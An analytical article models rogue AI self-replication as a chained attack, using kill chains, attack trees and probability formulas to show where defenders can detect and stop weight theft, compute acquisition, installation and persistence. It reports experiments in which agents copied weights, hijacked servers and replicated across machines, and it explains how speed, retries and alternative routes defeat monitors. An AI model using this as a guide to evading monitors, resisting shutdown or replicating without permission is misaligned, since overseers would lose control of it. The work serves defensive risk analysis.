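# Modeling autonomous AI replication as a chained attack with detection points

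## The steps of replication, drawn as a chain and as a tree

In rogue replication, an AI system copies itself onto computers where it then runs without authorisation or human control. The copy is ordinary data. A language model consists mainly of its weights, a file of learned numbers that can exceed a hundred gigabytes, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model. The system also includes a runtime, which loads the weights and generates text, and a harness, the software that lets the model act as an agent by running commands in a loop. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as moving a full working copy, with weights, application code and runtime environment, to another machine without human supervision.

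Companies routinely start and stop copies of models, so copying alone is no cause for alarm. Replication is "rogue" when it happens without permission. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the outcome of rogue replication as a self-sustaining population of agents that outlives its original task, including instances that their owner believes it has switched off. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, uses the related term "rogue deployment" in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The term means a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Such agents could stay inside an AI company's own data centre permanently, whereas rogue replication requires a new copy on a machine that nobody authorised it to use.

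*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) separates propensity, whether a system seeks to replicate, from capability, whether it succeeds if it tries. The evidence on propensity is mixed. In one test the paper cites, more than half of the models attempted to copy themselves under operational pressure, after the testers had given them access to a server cluster. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even though the capability it measured rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

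The separation matters for any calculation, because a model of the steps yields only the probability that an attempt succeeds once it has begun. A person can also start the attempt. Air and colleagues point out that criminals and state-aligned groups have reasons to release self-copying agents on purpose. Further training can remove refusals from any model whose weights are public, so the original model's low propensity to attempt replication offers little protection against such groups. METR similarly sorts its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Opportunity covers whether an attempt would get past the safeguards in place, so it includes detection.

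### From autonomous replication to rogue replication

METR, then the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, introduced the idea to AI evaluation in July 2023. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, proposed measuring an ability called autonomous replication and adaptation. A system has this ability to the extent that it can, unaided, make money, turn money or other resources into computing power, install and improve itself on new systems, and notice when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

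Researchers built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude and gave them twelve tasks, from finding a password in a file system to carrying out a phishing attack. The agents completed only the easiest ones. When an agent refused, a human overseer rewrote the refusal into a plan to go ahead, because the study was measuring ability, not willingness. The overseer did this ten times in the phishing run, for about 6% of the agent's actions.

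Kinniment and colleagues' definition deliberately does not require a system to get its own weights out of its developer's computers, a step that security analysts call weight exfiltration. They wanted a threshold that would still bound the risk if someone had already leaked or stolen the weights, so their version of the problem starts one step later than an escape does.

METR's post *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* followed in November 2024. Air and colleagues credit it with treating agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, cites it for three abilities that already read as a sequence: acquiring computing resources, copying weights to new servers, and adapting to attempts at shutdown.

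Later tests focused on the copying itself. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) required the AI system to transfer its own parameters to the target machine and run there, so that the replica could survive on a local network with no outside connection. Company policies, however, came to give replication less weight. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy first treated autonomous replication as a threshold for stricter safeguards, downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024, and removed it from the thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it into a research category that no longer delays a release.

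### Why a chain gives the defender several chances

Security analysts had a format for such sequences long before anyone applied it to AI. In US military doctrine a kill chain runs from finding a target to assessing the strike, and a failure at any link interrupts the whole. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, carried the idea over to computer intrusions. Writing at the defence company Lockheed Martin, they divided an intrusion into seven phases:

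1. reconnaissance, the choice and study of a target;
2. weaponization, the packing of malicious code into something deliverable;
3. delivery, often by email;
4. exploitation, when the code runs;
5. installation of a lasting foothold;
6. command and control, when the foothold contacts its operator;
7. actions on objectives, such as stealing data.

The intruder has to complete all seven phases, so the defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them. Repeated attacks also help the defender, because returning attackers tend to reuse tools. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with three attempts over seven months. In December the defenders block the delivery and, by studying what they caught, find a previously unknown exploit. In March the attacker's new packaging and delivery infrastructure get past the existing defences at those phases, but the attacker reuses the exploit, and at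 least one mitigation holds. By June the defenders have countermeasures from weaponization through to command and control. The conclusion that persistent attackers have no inherent advantage holds only if defenders adapt faster than attackers do.

Detecting an intruder is different from stopping one. For each phase of an attack, Hutchins and colleagues list the tools that only detect in one column and those that deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive or destroy in others. For replication, a detection point is a step at which a defender can both observe the attack and act on what they see. A step's miss rate is the probability that the attack gets past it without anyone detecting and stopping it, so an alert that nobody reads does not lower the miss rate.

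Experimenters measure the attacker's progress with two rates. The transition rate is the share of runs that complete a step, counting only runs that completed the previous one. The end-to-end rate is the share of all runs that complete every step.

Replication fits this format imperfectly. In an ordinary intrusion, the malware has to contact its operator, which gives network monitors traffic to look for. A replica that carries its own weights makes its decisions locally and, as Air and colleagues note, has no external dependencies once the transfer is complete. The attack can therefore skip the command-and-control phase, which removes a detection point. However, defenders can look for a very large file transfer and a sudden load on graphics processors, neither of which ordinary malware produces.

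Repetition is also a less certain advantage for defenders. Each hop (one full replication from a machine already held to a new one) gives them another chance to observe the same behaviour. But the agents in Air and colleagues' experiments varied their transfer methods and configurations from run to run, so a defender who has studied one replica may not recognise the next by its details.

### Attack trees

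A chain cannot represent alternative steps. If an intruder can get in by either of two doors, blocking one does not stop the intruder. In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) offered a notation that can represent these alternatives. The attacker's goal is at the top, and each level below splits a goal into subgoals. An OR node requires any one of its subgoals, while an AND node requires all of them.

His example is opening a safe. A burglar can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange in advance for someone to install it badly. These are alternatives, so they go under an OR node. One way to learn the combination is to overhear it. For that, the burglar must listen in on a conversation and the owner must say the combination during it, so these two conditions go under an AND node.

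The analyst assigns values at the bottom of the tree and calculates the values above them by fixed rules. If each method is marked as possible or impossible, an OR node is possible when any of its children is, and an AND node only when all of them are. If each method has a cost, an OR node takes the cost of its cheapest child and an AND node the sum of its children's costs. Schneier uses these costs to test a countermeasure. Making the cheapest branch of an OR node more expensive raises the node's cost only to that of the next cheapest branch. Suppose the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination, and the safe's owner pays that person enough to raise the price of the bribe to $80,000. The cost of the whole attack rises only to $60,000, because threatening the person is then cheaper than bribing them.

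A kill chain is in effect a tree with a single AND node whose children come in a fixed order. An attack tree adds alternatives but doesn't show which step comes first or how long a step takes, both of which matter for replication.

### ATT&CK and a threat matrix for rogue agents

The third tool, ATT&CK, adds detail by cataloguing what intruders do. MITRE, a US nonprofit research organisation, maintains it. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) defines a tactic as a short-term goal of the attacker, such as gaining credentials, and a technique as a means of reaching it. The paper places the catalogue between the kill chain, which conveys an attacker's broad progress but not individual actions, and databases of exploits, which list individual flaws without the circumstances in which anyone would use them. The entries come largely from publicly reported incidents. The first public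 release, in 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. According to MITRE's *Updates* for October 2026, the part covering company networks now has 227 techniques under 15 tactics, with new entries on attacks that target or use AI.

Strom and colleagues warn against treating the catalogue as a checklist. Intruders run a common command that displays a computer's network settings, but technicians routinely run it too, so alerting on every use would overwhelm an analyst. They recommend recording such events without raising an alarm. Much of replication also resembles ordinary work, since people routinely move models and start servers for legitimate reasons, so a step that leaves a trace does not necessarily have a low miss rate.

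A threat matrix for loss of control, released in 2026 by a practitioner who had led cybersecurity at a growing company, applies this format to an AI agent. It treats the agent as an insider threat because, like a disloyal employee, the agent starts inside the organisation with some legitimate access. The author assumes that the agent is already pursuing goals its developer did not intend and that its abilities are at or beyond the current frontier, but does not specify the agent's starting permissions or how strong the developer's security is. The matrix has six tactics and 25 techniques. Each technique is labelled "Full" if agents have completed it end to end, "Partial" if they have performed part of it, "Theoretical" if the literature raises it as a possibility, or "Proposed" if only the author has suggested it.

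| Tactic | The agent's goal | Labels of its techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Learn about itself, its surroundings and its monitors | 2 Full, 2 Partial |
| Defence evasion | Get past logs, safety classifiers and human oversight | 4 Partial |
| Resource acquisition | Obtain money, compute, information or human help | 1 Full, 3 Partial |
| Exfiltration | Copy weights or valuable data out | 1 Full, 1 Partial |
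| Replication | Run independently on new machines | 3 Partial, 1 Theoretical |
| Persistence | Keep running despite attempts at removal | 2 Partial, 1 Theoretical, 4 Proposed |

The evidence is weaker toward the bottom of the table. No technique under replication or persistence is labeled "Full", and most of the persistence techniques are conjectural. ATT&CK could not include such techniques and remain based on observed use.

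The author acknowledges having no formal background in AI safety and doesn't claim completeness. The tactics are listed in a general order, but several can run at once. The labels come mostly from controlled tests in which the testers had often told the agent to perform the action, so they describe capability, not propensity. Many of those tests are at least a year old, and the author recommends repeating them with every major model release.

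At least one label is already out of date. The matrix rates recursive replication, in which a copy goes on to make further copies, as "Theoretical" because models score near 0% on the full task. In May 2026 Air and colleagues reported that an open-weight model completed a chain of three hops across four machines from a single prompt, without human help. Recursive replication therefore no longer exists only in the literature, although the targets each had a planted weakness and no layered defences, so the result does not show what would happen on a well-defended network.

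The matrix also has a single tactic for defence evasion, as ATT&CK did until MITRE's *Updates* for April 2026 split it into Stealth and Defense Impairment. The split is useful for counting detection points because hiding one action from a monitor affects one step, while disabling the monitor may also leave the defender unable to detect any later step. Risk analysts call such a factor a common cause, meaning that it makes several steps succeed, or several detectors fail, together.

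*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) profiles an escaping agent with the Diamond Model, which describes an intrusion by its adversary, capability, infrastructure and victim instead of its steps. The paper cautions that some assumptions built into tools for analysing human attackers, including that an intrusion is sequential, may not map cleanly onto AI behaviour. An agent can work on several tasks at once and at machine speed. This objection mostly concerns the order and timing of steps, because a copy still needs weights and a computer to run, whichever the agent obtains first.

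### The tree of replication

Five subgoals recur in these accounts, and they closely resemble the four domains of RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark of replication skills. The outline below shows them in the form Schneier recommends for larger trees.

Goal: copies keep running and spreading without authorisation. This needs all five of the following (AND).

1. Obtain the weights, by any one route (OR):
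   - steal a closed model's weights from its developer, or pick up weights that someone else has stolen;
   - download an open-weight model, or copy it from the machine where it already runs.
2. Obtain compute, by either route (OR):
   - rent it, which takes money and an account (AND);
   - hijack it, which takes a reachable machine with suitable hardware and a way in (AND).
3. Install and run: transfer the files, start the model and start the harness (AND).
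4. Persist: keep copies running despite attempts to remove them.
5. Repeat: the new copy carries out the steps itself.

Discovery and defence evasion are included in the probabilities attached to the nodes, rather than as nodes of their own. An agent needs them only as means to raise its chance of success, or lower the defender's chance of noticing, at each of the other steps.

The two routes to compute fail at different steps. Renting is cheap for a small model. Two of Air and colleagues' models replicated on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor that they say costs one to two dollars an hour. Opening an account may be harder. In the evaluations behind the threat matrix, agents consistently failed the identity checks that financial services require of new customers, although newer models may do better.

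Hijacking a machine avoids payment and identity checks, but the machine must have enough graphics memory and disk space. Few internet-facing servers have suitable processors, and Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is likely to be finding ones that are both reachable and exploitable. Their experiments gave the agent the target's address, so it didn't have to search. Because an agent can take whichever route is easier, stricter identity checks at rental companies make replication harder only until hijacking is the easier route, and securing servers better helps only until renting is easier.

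Installation turns an intrusion into a replication. Air and colleagues place their last milestone here, when the new copy answers requests. A defender who finds the intruder before then has an ordinary break-in to clean up.

Persistence is less a step than a race. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes agents that treat any single machine as disposable, and gives the condition under which this works:

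$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

Here the first symbol is the rate at which new copies start and the second is the rate at which defenders remove them. Epidemiologists would express the same condition with a reproduction number, the average number of working copies that one copy makes before someone removes it. The population grows when this number is above one. A longer dwell time, the time between an intrusion and its discovery, gives a copy longer to make others. Because of the repeat step, a detection is also worth more before the first copy runs, when stopping the attack ends it, than later, when removing one copy out of twenty leaves nineteen.

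### Closed and open-weight models

Models differ most at the first node. A closed model, whose developer keeps the weights secret, has to exfiltrate its weights or depend on someone else stealing them. Exfiltration happens inside the developer's own systems, where the developer controls the network, can limit how much data leaves, and knows which file to guard. For an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, this step takes no effort and nobody monitors it. In most of the successful runs in Air and colleagues' experiments, the agent copied the weights from the machine it was already using. In a smaller share, it chose to download them from a public model library without any suggestion from the researchers.

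*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks in which malicious instructions, hidden in an email or a web page, take over an AI application that reads them. Since no current technique reliably prevents that first step, the paper advises defenders to assume it will succeed and to break the chain later. The same reasoning applies to replication by an open-weight model. Defenders can't prevent its weights from being copied, so they have to break the chain at compute, installation or persistence, largely on machines that belong to cloud companies and other third parties.

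Once its weights leak, a closed model is permanently in the same position as an open-weight one. *The Closing Window* notes that authorities might be able to intervene if only a limited group held the weights, but that it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made further copies. The remaining protection depends on the hardware the model needs. Air and colleagues expect the most capable models to need specialised infrastructure, and far more of it than their small models did. *The Closing Window* considers it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on an unmonitored cluster. These views are compatible because a model may be too large for an agent that hijacks single servers to run, but not for anyone who controls a modest data centre.

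An agent can also skip the first node. In the same experiments, Claude and GPT models, which had no access to their own weights, broke into the target and installed an open-weight Qwen model instead. This is not self-replication by a strict definition, because the successor was a different and usually weaker model. But the successor had a working harness, so the defender still has to deal with an unauthorised agent.

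Bollinger and colleagues describe another detour, in which an agent needs no weights because it buys access to a commercial model over the internet, something it can currently do under a pseudonym. Copies of its harness could then run on almost any computer, without graphics processors. But unlike a self-contained replica, the agent depends on the model provider, because every step of its reasoning passes through the provider's servers. A provider that recognises the traffic can cut the agent off.

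## How success and detection probabilities combine

The simplest model of a replication attempt takes the five subgoals of the tree in order and gives each of them two numbers. One is $s_i$, the probability that the agent completes step $i$ once it has reached it. The other is the step's miss rate, $m_i$. The agent gets past the step unnoticed with probability $s_i \times m_i$, and it finishes the chain unnoticed only if it does this at every step:

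$$P(\text{finish unnoticed}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} s_i m_i$$

Strictly speaking, $m_i$ must be the miss rate among successful attempts, since a failed break-in may leave more traces than a successful one. The table applies the formula to made-up values.

| Step | Success $s_i$ | Miss rate $m_i$ | Product | Attempts still running unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain the weights | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 64% |
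| Obtain compute | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 26% |
| Install and run | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 12% |
| Persist | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 6.9% |
| Repeat | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 3.3% |

Without monitoring, the agent would finish in about 10% of attempts, the product of the five success rates. A defender who catches one attempt in five at each step cuts that to about 3.3%. Each monitor is weak by itself, but the agent gets past all five with a probability of only $0.8^5$, or about 33%.

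The model multiplies ten numbers together, so halving any one of them halves the result. A better monitor therefore helps as much at the first step as at the last. Its position matters only if the defender takes time to respond.

The product does not show what happens to the other 96.7% of attempts. Suppose the monitors catch a fifth of the attempts that reach each step, whether or not those attempts would have succeeded. The defender then detects about 42% of all attempts, and another 55% fail undetected. A company that counts only the attempts it catches therefore misses more than half of all attempts, and most of the ones it misses fail in the first two steps.

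### When multiplying is exact

It may seem that this calculation requires the steps to be independent of one another, as coin tosses are. It doesn't, provided that each rate is conditional on the earlier steps, as a transition rate is. *Probabilistic Models for Military Kill Chains* (2025) builds its models on this point. Because no step of a kill chain can succeed unless the previous one did, the usual formulas for independent trials do not apply. The chain rule of probability does:

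$$P(A_1, \dots, A_n) = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1) \cdots P(A_n \mid A_1, \dots, A_{n-1})$$

The rule holds for any events, however strongly they depend on one another. Counting shows why. Suppose 10,000 agents start, 8,000 obtain weights, 4,000 of those go on to obtain compute, and so on down to 1,008 that complete the last step:

$$\frac{8000}{10000}\times\frac{4000}{8000}\times\frac{2400}{4000}\times\frac{1680}{2400}\times\frac{1008}{1680}=\frac{1008}{10000}$$

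Each intermediate count appears once above the line and once below, so all of them cancel. What remains is the end-to-end rate, about 10%.

Analysts assume independence when they multiply rates from separate sources, such as a weight-theft rate from one benchmark, a break-in rate from another and a detection rate from a company's security logs. The break-in rate then describes the agents in that benchmark, not agents that have just stolen a model's weights. The product is right only if success at one step is unrelated to success at the next, which is often false.

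Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested how well such products of probabilities predict what AI agents do. They used ten tasks, mostly from a general benchmark of terminal work, coding and logic problems, and divided each into milestones. They ran the agent 100 times from the start of each task and 100 times from each milestone. The milestone runs began from states that earlier successful runs had reached, so the measured success rates were close to true conditional probabilities.

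Højmark and colleagues first counted a run as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in order. The true success rate then fell outside the 97.5% confidence interval for the product of the milestone probabilities on just one task. When they counted any run that ended with the right answer, the true rate fell outside the interval on seven of the ten tasks. The product was consistently too low because agents had reached the answer in ways that the milestones did not include. The researchers had chosen highly sequential tasks, which should have favoured the method, and they expect the error to grow as tasks become more complex.

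Replication also counts as a success whichever route the agent takes. The product of milestone rates is the probability of success by one particular route, so it is a lower limit on the probability that the agent replicates by any route.

A step's measured success rate also depends on the state the agent starts from. Some evaluators start the agent from a human-written solution to the earlier steps, which saves effort when agents rarely complete those steps themselves. The prepared machine may be easier to work from because it is tidier than one an agent would have left, or harder because the agent lacks notes it would have made along the way. If the difference affects success, the measured rate is not the conditional rate that the chain rule needs.

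### Retries

So far each step has allowed a single attempt. An agent whose attempt fails quietly can usually try again. Suppose each attempt succeeds unnoticed with probability $a$, ends in detection with probability $d$, and otherwise changes nothing, so that the agent can repeat it. The agent may pass the step on the first attempt, on the second after one quiet failure, on the third after two, and so on:

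$$a + (1-a-d)\,a + (1-a-d)^2 a + \dots = \frac{a}{a+d}$$

The probability of a quiet failure does not appear in the formula. Quiet failures delay the agent but do not change the probability that the step eventually succeeds, which depends only on the ratio of $a$ to $d$.

The table compares two agents facing the same monitor, which detects 5% of attempts.

| | Skilled agent ($a = 0.2$) | Less skilled agent ($a = 0.02$) |
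|---|---|---|
| Average number of attempts before the step ends | 4 | 14 |
| Chance of passing one step | 80% | 29% |
| Chance of passing five such steps | 33% | 0.2% |

The less skilled agent does worse because it needs more attempts, and each one gives the defender another chance to detect it. Greater skill therefore lowers the overall risk of detection, even though the less skilled agent is no easier to detect on any single attempt. A tenfold difference in success per attempt becomes a more than 170-fold difference in success over five steps.

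If a new model succeeds ten times as often as its predecessor, an unchanged monitor is much less effective against it. To hold the skilled agent to a 29% chance of passing the step, the defender would have to detect half of all attempts instead of one in twenty. If nobody is watching, $d$ is zero and any agent with a nonzero success rate eventually passes, even if it scores low on a test that allows only one attempt.

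*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) applies the same reasoning to networks. In its model, every defence eventually fails, and the delay it imposes is useful only if the defender has some chance of detecting the attacker in the meantime. When most attempts go unnoticed, the defender needs either many defences or defences hard enough to force many attempts.

The paper also considers attackers who start a new campaign after the defender has removed them. If one campaign finishes unnoticed with probability $P$, at least one of $N$ independent campaigns does so with probability $1-(1-P)^N$. With $P$ at 3.3%, as in the first example, the chance over twenty campaigns is 49%. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* concedes that this formula ignores repairs. For example, a forced password change after one attack also shuts out every other attacker who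 had learned that password. The omission could be large for AI agents, because copies of one model may well rely on the same weaknesses.

### What a failure costs the agent

The retry formula assumes that a failed attempt leaves the agent where it was. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, examine what changes if a failure destroys earlier progress. They consider a task of $k$ milestones, each with the same small success probability $p$, and an agent that can make $B$ attempts in total. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it completes the task with a probability of about

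$$B\,p^k$$

and if it keeps every milestone it has passed, with a probability of about

$$\frac{(Bp)^k}{k!}$$

Both approximations hold only while the result is small. Doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk in the first case. In the second case, with four milestones, it multiplies the risk by sixteen because the agent can use the extra attempts on whichever milestone is blocking it.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to a real test. In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues gave agents built on Google's Gemini 1.0 models a set of self-proliferation tasks. On one task, the agents had ten unaided runs at each of four milestones and failed all forty. Those models are long out of date, but the question of how many attempts are safe to allow arises in any test where an agent never succeeds. If a failure resets the task, these results allow up to 185 attempts while keeping the chance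 of completion at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they allow only ten.

An agent trying to replicate can probably retry most steps in the chain without losing earlier progress. If it fails to rent a server, it still has the weights, and if it fails to start a model on a hijacked machine, it usually still has access to the machine. It loses progress mainly when a defender notices and takes away something it has gained. Monitoring also limits the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being detected, an agent gets about twenty attempts on average before a defender notices.

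The calculation applies to real use only if the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone than it was in the test, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state that the test cannot verify this condition.

### Alternative routes

An agent that has two separate ways to reach its goal fails only if both fail. Suppose it would succeed by the first route with a probability of 3% and by the second with 10%, and the two are independent. The chance that at least one works is

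$$1 - (1-0.03)(1-0.10) = 12.7\%$$

Closing the first route entirely leaves a 10% risk, so it removes only about a fifth of the total. Closing the second leaves 3%. The same limit applies to the safe owner in Schneier's example.

With several routes, each made up of several steps, the overall probability takes a form that the Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) calls an "OR-of-ANDs":

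$$P = 1 - \prod_{\text{routes}} \Bigl(1 - \prod_{\text{layers}} b_k\Bigr)$$

Here $b_k$ is the probability that the attacker gets past layer $k$ of the defences on a route. Adding layers helps the defender. If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past each of three layers, the route works only 0.1% of the time. But if there are a hundred such routes, the attacker has about a 9.5% chance that at least one works.

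The Alliance, an industry body, gives a second example in which an attacker wants a company's production data. A direct attack on the database has a one in a billion chance of success, while phishing a developer and using the passwords stored in their browser has a 0.045% chance. Almost all of the attacker's total chance of success therefore comes from phishing, so strengthening the database's own protections would barely reduce it. The paper compares its formula to the Drake Equation and presents its numbers as illustrations. They help show how the probabilities of different routes combine, but they can't be used to estimate how likely a real attack is to succeed.

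*How hard can it be?* (2024), which turns attack campaigns from MITRE's catalogue into attack trees, uses a different rule for alternatives. It assumes that the attacker knows every probability in the tree and takes the route most likely to succeed, so the value of an OR node is the maximum of its children, 10% in the example above. The paper describes this as a worst case, which it is for an attacker who gets one attempt, but an agent that can try both routes has a higher chance of success, 12.7%.

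Even that higher figure assumes that a failure on one route does not alert anyone to the other. Suppose instead that on either route the defender catches the agent in 40% of attempts and then shuts it down for good. An agent that starts with the 3% route succeeds there 3% of the time, and the defender catches it 40% of the time. It goes on to the second route in the remaining 57% of cases:

$$0.03 + 0.57 \times 0.10 = 8.7\%$$

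That is worse for the agent than ignoring the first route. If it starts with the better route, its probability of success is $0.10 + 0.50 \times 0.03 = 11.5\%$. An extra route therefore helps only if the agent can tell which route is better, or if a failed attempt is unlikely to be detected. For the same reason, a well-monitored route that looks promising but cannot succeed lowers the agent's chances on all the others.

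### Passing values up the tree

An analyst with a full attack tree has to combine AND and OR nodes at several levels. In *Foundations of Attack Trees* (2005), Mauw and Oostdijk worked out when Schneier's method of calculating upward from the leaves gives a correct answer. They first showed that any attack tree reduces to a single OR node over a list of bundles, where each bundle is a set of actions that together achieve the goal. Their example, a tree of ways to get a free lunch, reduces to six bundles.

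The tree and the list describe the same attacks, so a sensible measure should give the same value for both. Mauw and Oostdijk proved that it does if the AND rule distributes over the OR rule, as multiplication distributes over addition. The cost of the cheapest attack meets this condition because adding a fixed cost and then choosing the cheaper option gives the same result as choosing first and adding afterwards. The probability of the most likely route also meets it.

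Treating routes that share a step as independent overstates the probability that at least one of them works. Suppose an agent obtains the weights with a probability of 0.5, and can then obtain compute by renting or by hijacking, each with an independent probability of 0.4. Calculating up the attack tree gives $1 - 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.64$ for obtaining compute, and $0.5 \times 0.64 = 32\%$ for obtaining both weights and compute. Reducing the tree to a list first gives two routes of 20% each, and treating them as independent gives $1 - 0.8 \times 0.8 = 36\%$. The second answer is too high because both routes need the same weights, but the list calculation counts obtaining them as two independent attempts.

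The Alliance's formula has the same weakness when routes share layers. *Core Collapse* acknowledges that they often do, and concludes that strengthening one shared layer can close many routes at once. In the replication tree, the weights are such a layer, at least for a closed model.

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, note that an analyst can still find the total probability by working upward through the original tree. The analyst multiplies the children's probabilities $x$ and $y$ at an AND node and computes $x + y - xy$ at an OR node. This works if the leaves are independent and no action appears under two branches.

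When one action serves two branches, the upward calculation fails even for simple measures. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues give an example in which the attacker must meet two subgoals. A single action costing 2 meets both, and the alternatives are an action costing 3 for the first subgoal and one costing 4 for the second. Working upward, the analyst counts the shared action twice and gets 4, but the attacker pays for it only once and spends 2. In a replication tree, a single stolen cloud account could provide both the weights and a machine to run them on. The paper proves that no fast general method exists for trees with shared actions unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false. This is a problem for very large trees, but the replication tree is small enough for an analyst to check every combination of actions.

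### The race between attack and response

A detection stops an attack only if the defender acts on it in time. Engineers who protect nuclear sites have long built this into their calculations. In *Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology*, a report from the US Sandia National Laboratories, Rivera, Robinson and colleagues (2013) call physical security "fundamentally a race". An intruder has no time limit until the guards learn of the intrusion, and then has to finish the remaining tasks before they arrive.

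The analyst adds up task times backward from the last task until the total exceeds the guards' response time. This marks the critical detection point, the last moment at which an alarm still leaves the guards enough time to respond. The analyst then multiplies the miss rates of the tasks up to that point and ignores all later ones. Rivera and colleagues observe that an intruder's best plan is to be stealthy before the critical detection point and fast after it.

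*Path Analysis*, a 2011 training exercise from the same laboratory, shows how much response time can matter. An intruder must complete eight tasks to sabotage a reactor site, and the guards need 146 seconds to respond. The critical detection point is the fourth task, after which the intruder needs another 164 seconds to finish. The chance of detection by then is about 81%, but the guards have only a 54% chance of interrupting the attack, because their response time varies and they sometimes arrive too late.

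If the guards respond in 90 seconds, the critical detection point moves one task later, so one more good sensor can detect the attack in time for them to interrupt it. The probability of interruption rises to 88% without any new equipment. Two more minutes of delay at the target raise it to 99%. The exercise then adds a vibration sensor to the inner fence, and the probability stays at 99%.

For an attack on computers, where task times vary a great deal, it is easier to work with rates. Suppose the agent completes a step at an average rate of $\alpha$ per hour and the defender detects it at an average rate of $\delta$ per hour, and that neither rate changes while the step is under way. The agent finishes first with probability

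$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\delta}$$

This is the retry formula again, with time in place of attempts. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) adds the time between detection and effective mitigation. If that response takes a fixed time $r$, the defender has to detect the agent first and the agent must then also fail to finish during the response:

$$P(\text{defender in time}) = \frac{\delta}{\alpha+\delta}\; e^{-\alpha r}$$

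However good the detectors are, the time mitigation takes limits how often a defender can prevent harm. In the paper's example, an attack needs 50 seconds on average to do harm. Even with instant detection, the defender prevents that harm only 55% of the time if mitigation takes 30 seconds, and only 9% of the time if it takes two minutes.

The next table applies the formula to a single step of replication, again with made-up values.

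| Agent's average time for the step | Average time to detection | Response time | Defender in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 60 minutes | None | 50% |
| 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 18% |
| 60 minutes | 6 minutes | 60 minutes | 33% |
| 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 6 minutes | 45% |
| 6 minutes | 60 minutes | 6 minutes | 3% |

With the second row as the baseline, detecting the agent ten times faster helps the defender less than responding ten times faster. In the last row, the defender has the faster response but the agent is also ten times faster, and the defender almost always loses. Only the ratios between the three times matter, so if the agent gets faster, the defender has to speed up both detection and response by the same factor to keep the same odds.

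Speed also reduces the chance of detection. *Defense in Depth* (2019) treats detection as a constant rate over the duration of each stage, so the probability of staying unseen through a stage of length $t$ is $e^{-\delta t}$. Multiplying these probabilities across stages adds the times in the exponent. If a defender would take ten hours on average to notice an agent, an agent that needs ten hours in total has a 37% chance of staying unseen, and one that needs five hours has a 61% chance. The defender can therefore lower the agent's chance of staying unseen by slowing it down. For example, copying a 100-gigabyte file takes more than two hours over a connection limited to 100 megabits per second, but less than two minutes at 10 gigabits per second.

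The time a defender has to respond depends on which later event makes the response useless. In the strictest version, the response has to arrive before the agent completes its next step. The Sandia method uses a looser deadline, and guards have until the end of the last task. For replication, the natural deadline is the moment the new copy starts to run. A defender who detects the theft of the weights can therefore still respond while the agent is finding compute and installing the model.

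A delayed alert also leaves the defender unsure how far the attacker has since progressed. *Defender Policy Evaluation and Resource Allocation Using MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Data* (2021) models the attack as a series of states, with a probability of moving from each to the next. It uses the state recorded in the logs and the length of the delay to calculate how likely the attacker is to have reached each later state. A response team can then start with the machines the attacker has probably reached, not only the one that raised the alarm.

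### What the arithmetic leaves out

All of these formulas assume an attempt has begun and end with one finished chain, so they leave out how often an agent tries and any further copies a working copy makes. Most of them also treat the rates as fixed, but an agent that learns from its failures has a higher $a$ on the tenth attempt than on the first, and one that realises someone is watching may change its behaviour altogether. Steps can also share causes, so an agent that passes one is more likely to pass the next.

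The formulas treat the attack as over once the defender has acted, but in practice a defender may remove one foothold and overlook another. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* notes that failed or partial interventions need a more elaborate model. The formulas also omit the resources that detection uses. A defender can lower a miss rate by raising an alarm at weaker signs, but the extra false alarms take up responders' time, which lengthens $r$.

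The number of steps is partly the analyst's choice. With a miss rate of 0.8 per step, 33% of attempts get through five steps undetected, but only 11% get through ten. If the analyst has only split each step in two, the defences haven't changed, so the miss rate for each half should rise to about 0.89. An analyst who picks a plausible number for each step can easily overlook this. Rivera and colleagues describe the same problem with task times. In their example, blowing a hole in a wall consists of six smaller tasks, and adding up a cautious time estimate for each can give a very different total from one cautious estimate for the whole.

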